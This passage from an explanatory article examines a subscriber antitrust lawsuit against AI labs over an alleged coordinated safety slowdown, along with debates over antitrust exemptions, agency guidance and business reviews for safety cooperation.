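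The complaint also points to contacts before the essay. In July, people at the leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. These facts show that the labs talked to each other, but not that anyone promised to slow down.

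The plaintiffs accept that AI can be dangerous and don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They say that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable because the models improve more slowly than they would under competition. They want triple damages and an order that bans joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates but leaves each company free to set its own.

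Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver is part of the case against him. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite it as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and cite OpenAI's decision to proceed without a waiver as evidence of intent. A company may ask for legal protection because the law is unclear, so the request is weak evidence of a secret promise. Treating it as evidence could also discourage other labs from asking publicly whether their plans are lawful.

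The plaintiffs may struggle most to identify what the companies agreed to do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators don't limit what either lab can build or sell, and the lab heads who supported a slowdown didn't publicly back the same plan. The plaintiffs can reply that the 1939 cinema case also concerned a proposal that competing distributors accepted without a detailed contract. But those distributors then changed how they did business, whereas Anthropic and Google both announced new models within two weeks of the lawsuit.

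Much of what the companies said may also be legally protected. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally let competitors lobby together for new laws, even laws that would hurt their rivals. The labs could argue that the same protection covers their calls for government standards. It wouldn't cover a private agreement to slow down before any law required it.

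Even if an agreement existed, the plaintiffs would have to prove that it harmed them. They sued less than a week after the essay was published, so most of the alleged loss had not yet happened. They would have to show which improvements they would have received without the agreement, and that a lab didn't delay those improvements for its own reasons. OpenAI, for example, had problems with its own agents before it paused training in September. Anthropic's later training delay is a clearer example for the plaintiffs, but Anthropic announced it alone.

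A recent ruling against Google's users shows how demanding this requirement can be. The Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims by consumers who said Google's deals to be the default search engine held back innovation. The consumers offered no evidence that better search options would have been available without the deals. The Buist plaintiffs will face the same question about better AI models if their case gets that far.

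So far the reported dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November). That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement or whether any subscriber lost money, so the case isn't yet evidence that safety cooperation has harmed customers.

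### The dispute over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the labs, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is much less than a general exemption. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law to start work. They may both be right, because discussing how to test a model carries much less legal risk than discussing how quickly to improve it.

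Some proposals in Congress would have protected more than conversations. Ohio Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have let companies exchange information about AI security risks in good faith. A second clause covered coordination to reduce those risks, including by delay. That clause could exempt at least part of a coordinated pause, the arrangement most likely to slow improvements for customers.

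Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. On 18 September, the Buist plaintiffs wrote that Congress had enacted no exemption. In November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should pass one.

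The Trump administration reacted with suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said three days after Amodei's essay that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express reported that he thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for an exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown, which is broader than the request in Amodei's essay.

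PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Aidan Gomez of Cohere opposed the waiver too. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also wanted a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

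Critics have a good argument against a broad antitrust exemption. Incumbents can already lobby for costly rules that keep newcomers out, and an exemption would also let them agree among themselves to slow down. The argument is weaker against a waiver limited to incident reports and test methods, which would give the labs little control over entry or release dates.

The White House Accord doesn't settle the matter either. It has the president's support, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' knowledge or informal approval of a plan doesn't make the plan immune from antitrust law. To be sure of protection, the companies would need an act of Congress or a regulator that Congress had given the necessary powers.

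### Guidance as an alternative

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust specialists with a range of political views whether AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate releases need special protection. Most wanted something less than an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but the antitrust agencies should explain how they would apply it.

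Some contributors wanted no change. One thought a standards body could handle safety under current law, but accepted that fear of lawsuits might prevent some useful cooperation. Another thought the labs had shown they couldn't be relied on to prevent the dangers, and preferred direct regulation of AI. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. Others feared that Congress would write a bad exemption, or recalled industries that had used safety as cover for anti-competitive standards.

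One contributor objected to the question itself. *Professional Engineers* arguably bars the agencies from balancing lost competition against greater safety, and if they did so, other industries would soon ask them to weigh other social goals. This contributor preferred agency guidance to legislation because guidance is easier to change.

The government used to offer general guidance on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000 included "safety zones" for agreements the agencies were unlikely to challenge. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. A project between two labs might have met the second condition, but one that included every leading lab probably wouldn't have. Neither zone covered agreements that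 were illegal per se.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so his suspicion of an exemption doesn't necessarily mean he opposes guidance. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. He wants any new text to say when a court should weigh a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

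A lab can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review", in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, the department told an electricity research institute that it didn't intend to challenge an exchange of information about cyber threats. A review is slower than general guidance but gives a more precise answer. One of the Chamber's contributors asked for prompt replies, and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the job well.

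Guidance and business reviews don't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The four subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the labs' plans. Only Congress can reliably prevent such cases. It could do so without a full exemption, for instance by extending the research act's limit on damages to safety pauses. Felstead suggests a similar amendment that would allow limits on output if they were temporary, open to review and clearly linked to a specific risk.

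### Whether legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation

A small legal risk can stop a useful exchange. Suppose swapping test results would save a lab $3 million a year, but its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing a $180 million case. The expected loss is $3.6 million before legal fees, so the lab declines, even though the exchange is very likely to be lawful. The calculation leaves out any public harm the exchange would have prevented.

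There is little public evidence that antitrust concerns deter labs from cooperating on safety. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine how labs can work together on safety standards. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, but the companies might also have wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid delaying a launch. None of the labs has publicly identified an exchange that it abandoned on legal advice.

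Legal uncertainty hasn't prevented basic cooperation among the largest labs. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and the safety work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, have gone ahead without an antitrust exemption. The uncertainty is more likely to affect agreements to delay a release and tests of unreleased models, where a result can reveal a competitor's plans.

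Uncertainty about antitrust law may affect small developers more than incumbents. OpenAI can pay specialists to draft an information-sharing agreement and defend it for years, but a company with revenue of $50 million may stay out. Published guidance would reduce that disadvantage, because a small firm could rely on the same examples as its larger rivals without paying for its own legal analysis. If the labs instead obtained private assurances for a small group of members, newcomers would remain unsure whether they could join or set up a similar exchange.
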